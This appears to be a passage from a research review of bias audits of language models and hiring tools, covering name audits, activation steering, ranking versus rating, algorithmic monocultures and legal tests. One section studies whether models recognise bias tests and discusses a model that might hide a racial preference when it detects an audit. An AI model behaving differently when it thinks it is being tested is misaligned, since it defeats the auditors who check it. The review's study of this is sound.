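Tripathy and Buckmann also compared the model's scores for "approve" and "deny", since these could have shifted without changing the decision. The margin between them didn't differ significantly by race either. Two other models, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave similarly even results. However, Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, so a model that treats people fairly in one task may not do so in another.

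Tripathy and Buckmann then examined what happened inside Gemma. The model processes a prompt in 48 successive layers, and each layer produces a vector that the next one uses. For every pair of applications, they subtracted the white-named version's vector from the Black-named version's. The average over all N pairs, at layer l, is

μₗ = (1/N) × Σ (h_Black − h_white)

where h is the vector at the point where the model is about to answer. The length of μ grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The model thus carried information related to race through nearly all its layers, although its decisions hardly differed. The difference was small relative to everything else in the vectors, at about 1% of their size in the two layers where the researchers checked.

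To find out whether this information could affect a decision, they added a multiple of μ to the vector while the model was working, a technique called activation steering:

new h = h + αμ

The steering test used 100 pairs, in which the model had originally approved 32 of the white-named applicants. With α at 40 in certain middle layers, steering those 32 applications in the "Black" direction turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Steering approved Black-named applications in the "white" direction had little effect. In Qwen2.5 14B, by contrast, decisions about Black-named applicants were easier to change. Steering Llama 3.1 8B made its answers incoherent.

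Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing decisions alone isn't enough, because the model suppresses the racial information without removing it. Their experiment shows that the information can affect decisions under some conditions, but those conditions were extreme. An α of 1 corresponds to the average difference that real names produced, and an α of 40 is forty times that. Since μ was about 1% of the size of the full vector, the push was about 40% of the vector's size. No applicant's name had such an effect in the 1,500 pairs.

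They ran a control in which both names came from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much less effective at changing decisions, but they were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same α gave a weaker push. A vector of equal length that had nothing to do with race would have been a better comparison. Length may also explain at least part of their finding that the difference from a late layer worked even better when they inserted it into a middle one, since the late-layer difference is longer.

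A stronger reason for concern is that the researchers could produce racial gaps by changing the instructions, without mentioning race. They also produced gaps by retraining a tiny part of the model, but they did this by rewarding it for refusing applicants with Black names, which any model that can read names could learn to do, with or without a hidden bias. The even approval rates are the relevant evidence about the decisions Gemma actually made, and its internal state doesn't make those decisions unfair. But a lender that rewrites the prompt or retrains the model can't rely on the earlier result and needs to test the new version.

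### Hidden signals that predict a name effect

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) used a less extreme push in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They derived a gender direction from how each model responded to texts with masculine and feminine language, then scaled the push to the range that such texts produce naturally, from −1 at the masculine end to 1 at the feminine end.

In one test, Cyberey and colleagues had four small models use the files of 1,000 German loan applicants to estimate the probability that each was a bad credit risk. They varied the applicant's gender by stating it, by adding a name that US records give for only one sex, and by steering the model internally. The table gives the resulting differences in percentage points. A negative number means the model rated men as worse risks.

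| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered name | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, stating the applicant's gender made almost no difference, but using strongly gendered names made a difference of over 4 points. Steering had indicated the larger effect. For Fin-Llama3 8B, a version adapted for finance, the results with stated gender suggested a bias against women, while the results with names and with steering suggested a bias against men. An audit that changed only the word "male" to "female" would have missed the effect in the first model and misread its direction in the second.

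The agreement between names and steering is less exact than the table suggests. The steering figure is the change for one unit on a scale that is two units long, so it isn't strictly comparable with a difference between men and women. The name effect also shrank quickly when the researchers loosened the cutoff to include names that were at least 90% male or female, with Llama's figure falling from 4.26 to 1.26 points. Names that never appear for the other sex may be unusual in other ways, such as the age or ethnic background they suggest, which could explain some of the difference.

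Steering doesn't always find bias. In tests on university admissions and medical questions, most models showed differences of less than one point with either method. Steering can also give the opposite result from stating race in the prompt. In a simulated criminal trial, Llama 3.1 8B convicted Black defendants 14 points less often than white ones when the prompt stated their race, but steering the same model towards the "Black" end of a racial direction raised convictions by about 3 points. For Saul-7B, a legal model, the steering effect was 20 or 5 points, depending on which texts the researchers used to find the direction.

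Because of these disagreements, steering is a poor substitute for checking a model's decisions and is more useful for suggesting what to check next. With Llama 3.1 8B, the steering result was a good reason to repeat the credit test with names, and that test found a difference in the model's actual answers.

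## Experiments that change the question put to the model

Name audits can produce conflicting results even for the same model. GPT-3.5 rated minority applicants higher in the audit of Texas teaching applications, but it accepted candidates with white names more often in the fourteen-model audit by Gao and colleagues. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits. Two found that models favoured women and minority groups, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results.

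Some audits had the model score a candidate, while others asked for a yes or no, a choice from a list or a salary. The six audits with a clear direction all showed the model one candidate at a time, so they can't disagree because some compared candidates side by side and others didn't. But they also used different files, names and models. To isolate the effect of the question, an experiment has to give the same model the same files and change only the question.

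### Salaries, scores and shortlists

In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B lists of eight first names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and asked for the best person for a job. GPT-3.5 chose white women's names most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. When the models instead read one biography at a time and proposed a salary, they offered women less than men in almost every occupation with a significant gap, by an average of 0.7% for GPT-3.5 and 1.2% for Llama 3.

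The same two models therefore favoured women in one task and men in the other. But the salary task asked a new question, changed the number of people in the prompt and added a biography, and any of these changes could have caused the difference. Rozado's contrast between pairs of CVs and single scores is similarly hard to interpret.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, used the same résumés in two tasks. They took 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made versions of each by adding languages, hobbies and activities associated with four ethnic groups and two genders, without using names. Eighteen models compared each version with a plain copy, with ties allowed, and also scored every version separately. In both tasks, the Chinese and white versions generally did best and the Indian and Malay versions worst. The gaps between men and women were smaller and less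 stable. The men's versions ranked above the women's in all four ethnic groups when scored separately, but the Indian and Malay women's versions ranked above the men's in the comparisons.

The question also affects which differences an audit can detect. Roy and colleagues had models judge the same résumés in six ways, including a yes-or-no decision and a score from 0 to 100. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones, but the model shortlisted all three versions every time. An audit that used only the yes-or-no decision would have missed this difference of more than 20 points, and it could miss a name effect in the same way.

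In their own name test, Roy and colleagues tested each résumé under 80 Indian names and compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, which have constitutional protection in India, with other surnames. Neither the scores nor the shortlisting decisions differed significantly between the two groups. Some individual scores were far apart, such as 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy" on the same IT résumé, but the researchers picked out these examples afterwards, and the differences went in both directions.

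### Six hundred requests for money

Lukk's benchmark tests the effect of the question more broadly, using requests for financial help instead of job applications. Lukk wrote 75 short appeals, using 1.29 million campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe as a guide to length and content. They describe 15 situations involving medical bills, rent or education, each with five versions of how the trouble began. In one situation, the person asking for help has lost shifts at work because their car no longer works, and the rent is overdue. Depending on the version, they give no cause, blame an accident, admit to putting off repairs, admit to drink-driving before a crash, or admit to drink-driving and say they have since started counselling.

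Each appeal appeared under the names of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women, making 600 requests in total. Every group had five names, chosen so that the groups' names sounded about equally competent and hard-working to survey respondents. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked sets of two, four or five requests, and divided $10,000 among the requests in the same sets.

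The table shows how the minority groups fared compared with white claimants, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A positive number means better treatment.

| Group | Rating, in points | Ranking, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | no significant difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

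All three groups received higher ratings, but some received lower rankings. The effects are small. A difference of 0.09 points is equivalent to one extra point in every 11 ratings, and a difference of 0.067 places to a drop of one place in every 15 lists. Gender made no significant difference to the ratings.

The evidence for a reversal comes mainly from the Asian claimants. The advantage for Black claimants disappeared in the rankings but did not turn into a penalty, and the interval for Hispanic claimants just includes zero. Lukk attributes the change to the format of the audit. But the models rated requests one at a time and ranked them in sets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of seeing several requests together.

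### Hiding the comparison

In the ranking and money tasks, Lukk also varied how obvious the test was. A transparent audit shows the model files that visibly differ only in the name. For race, this meant four copies of the same appeal under a white, a Black, a Hispanic and an Asian name. A disguised audit hides the contrast by giving each person a different appeal. To keep the comparison fair, Lukk rotated the groups through the situations and positions:

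| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, situation 1 | Black, situation 2 | Hispanic, situation 3 | Asian, situation 4 |
| 2 | Black, situation 3 | White, situation 4 | Asian, situation 1 | Hispanic, situation 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, situation 4 | Asian, situation 3 | White, situation 2 | Black, situation 1 |
| 4 | Asian, situation 2 | Hispanic, situation 1 | Black, situation 4 | White, situation 3 |

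Across the four prompts, each group appears once in every situation and once in every position. If a model gives more money to whoever is in situation 1, or to whoever comes first, every group gains equally.

Disguising the test greatly changed how the models divided the money. In the transparent race prompts, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting the money equally in only about a third of prompts. In the disguised race prompts, the median model split the money equally only 2% of the time. An equal share would have been $2,500. The average gap between white and minority claimants was $36 in the transparent prompts and $121 in the disguised ones. For gender, the gaps were $25 and $102.

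These averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so they don't tell us which group gained. They also can't average out to zero when the differences are due to chance. Suppose that, after the balancing has cancelled the effects of situation and position, a woman still gets $1,000 more or less than the man in her prompt at random. Over Lukk's 240 disguised gender prompts, the average gap from chance alone would be about

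0.8 × 1,000 / √240 = $52

Although the $1,000 is invented, equal splits remove this kind of variation, while disguised prompts don't. Some of the increase from $36 to $121 may therefore be noise. Lukk could have measured that noise with a placebo set, in which names from a single group are divided into made-up groups, but didn't include one.

The cause of the trouble mattered far more than the name. When five requests differed only in their cause, people with an outside cause, such as an accident, received an average of $469 more than people who had made a poor choice. Those who had made a poor choice received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. People who said they had begun to put things right received an average of $795 more, or about $590 more without Grok 4.20, which gave them an extra $3,508. In the rankings, each of these differences exceeded one full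 place, while the largest racial difference was 0.067 places.

The contrast in dollars is smaller when the prompts are disguised. On a subset of those requests, the median model gave people whose situation had an outside cause $165 more than people who had made a poor choice, which isn't far above the $121 racial gap. The $165 gap rose to $280 when the prompt mentioned who would benefit most, and to $381 when it mentioned who was most deserving.

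### Whether models treat the prompt as a test

The models divided the money equally when only the names differed. Lukk suggests that they may detect an audit, or that the prompt may resemble bias tests in their training data. Lukk also allows that equal shares may be the right answer when nothing relevant differs.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, provide some evidence for the second idea. They gave six open models prompts about people with a physical attribute such as long hair, then measured which pronouns the models preferred. Adding an instruction, or mentioning gender, generally shifted the preference from "he" towards "they". However, some of the changed prompts asked for the first "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind instead of the first "word". This different question could change the answer even if the model had never encountered a bias test.

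Lukk argues that equal splitting is specific to race and gender, because the median model split the money equally in only 3% of prompts when the requests differed only in their cause. But a cause, unlike a name, can be a reason to give someone more money. A better comparison would use a detail that is as irrelevant as the name but unrelated to race or gender.

### The same test on job, loan and hospital files

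Vohra and Ravikiran included that comparison when they tested whether Lukk's result holds in other kinds of decisions. They used 12 each of fictional résumés, credit files and descriptions of emergency patients from a public collection called AgentFairBench. They put each of Lukk's 40 names on every file and gave the files to five models (Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The models rated files from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, and ranked sets of four. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests in total, including follow-up tests.

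Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering three kinds of decision, three tasks and four group differences (Black, Hispanic and Asian against white, and women against men). To allow for the number of tests, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that count as significant. None of the 36 differences was significant after the correction.

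The main test, chosen before any data was collected, was whether the hiring difference between Black and white applicants changed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The interval includes a reversal as large as Lukk's, so the test isn't strong evidence against one.

Black applicants were still rated slightly higher, by 0.047 points in hiring (0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 in lending (0.016 to 0.074), about half the advantage Lukk found. The lending interval implies a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003, which would normally count as significant, but with 36 tests the smallest p-value generally has to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. A small advantage in ratings remains quite plausible. In medical triage, which decides how urgently patients need care, the difference was only 0.003 points.

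When the models answered yes or no to hiring questions, the callback gap was 0.2 points, and the interval excludes the 2-point gap found among large US employers. The estimate is very precise even though it comes from only 12 résumés, probably because the résumé itself determined nearly every answer.

One rewording of the instructions at first seemed to create a bias, with Black names scoring 0.32 points below white ones. Vohra and Ravikiran traced this apparent effect, more than three times the size of the one in dispute, to a mistake in their own schedule for assigning names to résumés, which had put more of the Black names on weaker résumés. When they compared the groups on the same résumés, the new wording changed the gap by only 0.01 points.

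### How small an effect the test could detect

A result that isn't significant may mean that there is no effect or that the test was too weak to find it. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and ran the analysis again:

| Disparity planted | Disparity recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
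| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The method detected the two larger disparities. Its estimates for the two smaller ones were close, but their intervals included zero, so the analysis would have shown no significant difference. Lukk's effects are nearer in size to the smaller two.

An equivalence test is a more informative check. It shows whether the data rule out an effect of a chosen size, rather than an effect of zero as in an ordinary test. For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran chose 0.067 places, the largest racial difference Lukk had found. The test rules out an effect of that size if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.067 and 0.067.

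The first 150 sets of résumés were too few, since they left room for an effect of up to 0.174 places. Vohra and Ravikiran then added 600 sets. The estimated difference between Black and white applicants became 0.008 places, with a standard error of 0.027, so the far end of the interval is

0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052

This is below 0.067, which excludes a hiring penalty of the published size for Black applicants. The paper discloses that the decision to collect the extra data came after the first result. But 0.067 was the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants, and Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The extended test therefore doesn't exclude a penalty of that size for Asian applicants.

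The rating test checked whether the data could exclude an advantage as large as Lukk's 0.09 points for Black claimants. The hiring ratings narrowly exclude it, since the far end of the interval was 0.084 points. The lending and triage ratings exclude it too.

The rankings in lending and triage are a different matter. The smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 times its standard error:

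lending: 2.8 × 0.047 = 0.132 places

triage: 2.8 × 0.083 = 0.232 places

Both figures are well above 0.067. A ranking penalty of the size Lukk reported could exist for borrowers or patients, and this study would probably have missed it.

### Why identical files end in a tie

Vohra and Ravikiran, unlike Lukk, told the models that they could give files equal ranks. They used four kinds of ranking prompt, including the placebo and irrelevant-detail sets that Lukk's benchmark lacked. Afterwards they showed the model a request it had answered and asked it what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from five options, one of which was a test of fairness or demographic bias. In the other, it answered in its own words.

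| Files in the prompt | Tied | Called a bias test, from options | Called a bias test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file under names from four racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| One file with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different files, names from four racial groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different files, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models ranked files as tied when they differed only in one detail, whether that detail was race or a hobby. This result weakens Lukk's argument that equal treatment in transparent prompts is specific to race and gender, although it comes from a ranking task and Lukk's evidence came mostly from dividing money.

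The tie also can't show whether a model is biased. When four files are the same in every relevant way, equal ranks are the correct answer, and both an unbiased model and a model that hides a racial preference when it recognises a test would give it. The experiment couldn't separate these two explanations. That would require comparing identical files that models recognise as a test with identical files that they don't, and the models nearly always called a set of identical files a bias test. When a transparent ranking audit ends entirely in ties, the measured racial gap is zero whether or not the model is biased, so only the disguised prompts can show a gap.

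How often models recognise a disguised audit depends on how the researcher asks. When choosing from a list of options, models called 70% of the disguised race prompts bias tests, but they also chose that answer for 74% of the placebo prompts, which contained no racial contrast. Offering "bias test" as an option evidently prompted many of these answers. When models answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised race prompts as bias tests. Models could often name the purpose of transparent prompts when asked later, but this doesn't show that recognising it affected the ranking.

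### The advantage of being listed first

Vohra and Ravikiran also estimated the order effect in their disguised rankings. The first-listed candidate gained an average of 0.11 places (0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to one place in every nine lists. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest name effect.

The order effect looks almost twice as large as the largest name effect, but the difference between the two, 0.045, has an interval from −0.167 to 0.057. The data therefore show that the order effect was comparable to or larger than any name effect, but not reliably larger. The comparison also somewhat favors names, because it uses the largest of twelve name effects, and chance tends to inflate the largest of a group of estimates.

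The direction of the effect matches Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute but not the results of Roy and colleagues. The effect may be small partly because the files came from four levels of quality, so they often differed widely in merit.

### Why the two studies may differ

Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that part of Lukk's reversal may come from forcing models to rank requests without ties. Some of Lukk's models gave equal ranks anyway, in 6.8% of the transparent race prompts but only 0.06% of the disguised ones, and these answers were counted as invalid. Including them barely changed the Asian penalty, from 0.067 to 0.065 places, but we can't tell from this what the other models would have done if ties had been allowed.

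Other results suggest that the forced ranking does not explain the whole penalty. When Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated the penalty from Lukk's data, it was larger in the disguised prompts (0.075 places) than in the transparent ones (0.050). Yet models rarely split the money evenly between the disguised requests when allowed to, so the forced ranking was probably not what kept them from treating those requests equally.

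The materials are another possible cause. Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's aid requests on their own five models and found a penalty of 0.064 places for Asian claimants and a rating advantage of 0.193 points for Black ones. Both effects are in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero. This gives some support to the idea that something in the aid requests produces the effects, but does not establish it or identify the feature responsible. None of the five models was among Lukk's fourteen, so differences between models could also have contributed.

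The files in the disguised rankings also differed. Lukk balanced requests that had the same kind of cause and belonged to the same category, while Vohra and Ravikiran mixed strong and weak files. A name is less likely to change the order when merit already separates the candidates, so Vohra and Ravikiran's result is more relevant to sorting a varied pool than to choosing among similar finalists. It also rests on 12 fictional files for each kind of decision. Lukk used more appeals, but the same author wrote them all.

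Both studies turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, but employers may leave it on. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated the hiring ratings with reasoning for two models, and the advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 points (0.012 to 0.138) to 0.009 (−0.071 to 0.088). The two intervals overlap, so the change could be due to chance. They didn't repeat the rankings, where reasoning might matter more because the model compares several candidates at once.

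## Evidence from hiring tools in use and from the people who follow their advice

The experiments so far used files that researchers had written or edited, and nobody's job depended on the results. The largest study of a hiring tool in real use is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the research behind Stanford HAI's article on AI screening. It uses the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for other employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

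### A tool that scored games

The pymetrics tool scored applicants on how they played 12 or 16 online games, which were meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. It wasn't a language model and didn't read résumés. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in pymetrics' database. The classifier then scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend".

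On average, the tool recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Employers made the final decisions, and the researchers don't know how each employer used the recommendations. The researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for people to read.

Bommasani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact on a racial group if that group fell below the 80% threshold and the difference was still statistically significant after they corrected for the number of positions.

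| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| The group's applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| People in the group who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.7%) | 105,118 (18.5%) |
| Extra recommendations if the rates had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 26% and 15% in the paper are shares of applications, not of applicants as Stanford HAI reports. The shares of applicants are higher.

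About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the analysis leaves out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated theirs. The researchers therefore expect they undercounted the affected applications.

The problem no longer showed when they pooled all the positions. The tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants was 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers had also pooled the data and found nothing that would prompt an investigation.

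Pooling can hide gaps in opposite directions because they cancel out. Suppose a tool recommends 70% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for a warehouse job, and the reverse for a finance job. If each group sends equal numbers of applications to both, each job fails with a ratio of 0.71, but the pooled rates are both 60%. Stanford HAI gives a similar example without the numbers. In the pymetrics data, though, only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so large gaps in opposite directions can't explain much. More likely, small gaps at most positions diluted the large gaps at about a tenth of them.

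The classifiers scored each person separately, using gameplay and not names, so none of this is evidence of a name or order effect. The gaps must come from differences in how people played and how the classifiers weighed those differences. They arose even though pymetrics tried to remove such gaps from every model before releasing it.

Records like these would be hard to interpret even if the tool had read names. Groups of real applicants can differ in experience, training and the jobs they apply for, and any of these differences can produce a gap. They can also hide a name effect by offsetting it. A correspondence audit avoids this problem, but it can't show how many real applicants a tool turns away.

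### People whom the tool always rejected

More than 500,000 people applied to two or more positions that used pymetrics. If each decision were independent of the others, the chance of being rejected every time would be the product of the separate rejection rates. At the average rate of 41.8%, the figure for four applications would be

0.418⁴ = 3.1%

The actual figure was 10%. Bommasani and colleagues did a more exact version of this calculation, using each position's own rejection rate. They found that, however many applications people had sent, they were rejected everywhere more often than they would have been if the decisions were independent.

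Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) were rejected from all ten. The paper's abstract features this percentage, but the result for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people.

Part of the explanation is that pymetrics stored the results of 12 games common to all positions and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against a person in every application for most of a year. Pymetrics also used 42 of the models for positions at more than one company. Anyone who applied to two positions that shared a model got the same score twice, though few people did.

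For comparison, the researchers examined the applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large employers, treating résumés with the same name and other key traits as one person. The results were close to what would be expected if employers decided independently. For example, among fictional applicants with two applications, 58.2% received no response to either, against a prediction of 57.7%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that repeated rejection of the same people may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor.

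This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants' résumés to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in quality. A weak applicant will collect rejections even from unconnected recruiters. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. Their data show that rejections were concentrated on the same people, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes or whether human recruiters would have spread them more widely.

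They also tested what would happen if people applied more widely. When they ran 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 models, or 11%. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions linked to their real choices through other applicants. It took 25 applications to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

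### Reviewers who follow the advice

Many employers have a person make the final choice, so a recommendation matters only if that person acts on it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct biased recommendations. They recruited participants online and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them.

Each participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were men with similar qualifications. Two of them were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was unqualified and served as an attention check. A participant who avoided him had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other.

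Participants first chose without advice and then with recommendations that the researchers had made up but presented as coming from an AI. The moderately biased recommendations favoured one group about three-quarters of the time. Wilson and colleagues based that level on a simulation with three real retrieval models, which preferred white candidates. The table shows how often participants picked two white candidates and one other:

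| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Usually favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

With moderate bias, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations. They resisted slightly when the bias was total.

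Following the advice was fairly reasonable here. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so the advice didn't lead to worse choices, and it is hard to tell from one set of five résumés that a tool is biased. The experiment can't show whether people would accept a clearly worse candidate, because the tool never recommended the unqualified one, and the researchers dropped the 15% of trials in which participants picked him anyway. But order and names matter most in close decisions, and in these the participants passed on the tool's bias almost unchanged.

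Having a low opinion of the tool did little to protect participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations poor were still 45 points less likely to pick mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when the tool always favoured the other group. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, fully biased advice changed choices by an average of only 4 points when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a familiar bias more easily.

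Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily a person links race with status. Taking the test seemed to make their choices about 13 points less stereotypical in some comparisons. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

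Most participants were not professional recruiters, but those with more hiring experience did not behave differently. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who distrusted AI tended to accept its advice when its recommendations were inconsistent. Wilson and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which people assessing German and Turkish candidates relied less on a tool once they noticed its bias.

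Human judgement isn't neutral either. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli (2022) in which the gap between men's and women's interview invitations was almost two-thirds smaller with automated screening by a simple language model than when recruiters read the CVs.

### What small effects add up to over 100,000 applications

If recruiters mostly follow the advice, the effects measured in experiments can be converted into numbers of people. Suppose that a tool judges 100,000 applications one at a time, and that

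- half of the applications come from each of two groups, with equally good files on average
- the tool says "yes" to 25% of one group, about the contact rate for white names in the study by Kline and colleagues, and to 24% of the other
- the recruiter follows every answer.

The first group gets 12,500 callbacks and the second 12,000, so the second group loses 500 callbacks to a 1-point gap. If it had sent only a tenth of all applications, it would have lost 100.

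A one-point racial gap is a fairly high assumption, since nine of the fourteen models tested by Gao and colleagues had smaller gaps. But 500 is a net figure, and judging by the discordant pairs in that audit, names could change many more decisions.

A gap of this size is easy to find in the full set of applications and nearly impossible to find in a single position. With n applications from each group and an overall "yes" rate p, the standard error of the gap is

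√(2p(1 − p) / n)

With 50,000 applications per group, the random error is 0.27 points, so a 1-point gap is easy to detect. For a position with 2,404 applications, the pymetrics average, the error is about 1.8 points, and a 1-point gap can't be distinguished from chance. Testing positions separately, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, reveals large gaps that pooling hides, but it can miss a small gap that is the same in every position.

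Now suppose that the tool compares the same applications in pairs instead. Each application appears in one pair, which makes 50,000 pairs, and the order within each pair is random. Assume also that

- one pair in five is close in merit
- the first-listed candidate wins 63.5% of the close pairs, as in Rozado's CV experiment
- order has no effect on the other pairs.

Of the 10,000 close pairs, the first-listed candidate wins 6,350 instead of the 5,000 expected from a tool that ignores order. Being listed second therefore costs 1,350 candidates a win. The share of close pairs is a guess. If it is c, the number of lost wins is

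50,000 × c × (0.635 − 0.5) = 6,750c

This gives 338 if 5% of pairs are close and 6,750 if all are. If more than about 7.4% of pairs are close, order deprives more people of a positive result than the 1-point gap does. The comparison is rough, because the tool accepts about a quarter of the files in the first calculation and half in the second. The 63.5% may also be too high for current models and more varied files, since Vohra and Ravikiran found only a small advantage to being listed first. A preference for the last-listed candidate would produce the same totals but harm different people.

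The effect grows if winners go on to further rounds and the tool keeps them in the same order. A candidate listed first in three close pairs in a row has a 25.6% chance (0.635³) of winning all three, while a candidate listed second each time has a 4.9% chance (0.365³). Without an order effect, both would have a 12.5% chance.

### Errors that fall at random and errors that repeat

These totals don't show how the errors are spread over people who apply to several employers. Suppose that everyone in a group of qualified applicants applies to the same ten employers, and that each employer's tool wrongly refuses 20% of them. The errors could be independent, or the ten employers could share a model that makes the same errors every time:

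| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong refusals per applicant | 2 | 2 |
| Applicants never wrongly refused | 11% | 80% |
| Applicants wrongly refused by all ten | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 |

An audit of any one employer would show the same error rate whether employers' errors were independent or identical. But if the errors are independent, almost everyone gets a fair chance somewhere, while if they are identical, a fifth of the applicants are wrongly rejected by every employer.

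Real employers probably fall between these extremes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proposed that more people will be rejected everywhere they apply as employers' systems share more components, such as training data or an underlying model. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from the same vendor, HireVue, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Companies that buy from different vendors may still be using the same language model, though different prompts and job descriptions would make its errors less alike.

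Name effects are likely to repeat at every employer that uses the model, and the damage is likely to repeat too when a popular file converter scrambles a résumé. Order effects should be closer to random, since a candidate who is last in one list may be first in the next. But they can also repeat if employers sort their lists the same way. For example, someone called Young will be near the end of every alphabetical list.

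### The legal tests

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, sex and certain other characteristics. It covers disparate impact, so a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidance on this law. Failing it can lead to an investigation but doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

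In the calculation above, the ratio is 24/25, or 0.96, so the tool passes the rule despite the 500 lost callbacks. A tool with a 1-point gap fails only if the higher group's rate is below 5%.

Federal enforcement has also weakened. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact. Private plaintiffs can still rely on it.

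New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates as the four-fifths rule does. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example seems to merge data from different positions and even different employers, the same step that made the adverse impact in the pymetrics data disappear. They also cite research finding that the law had limited effect because employers can decide whether it covers them.

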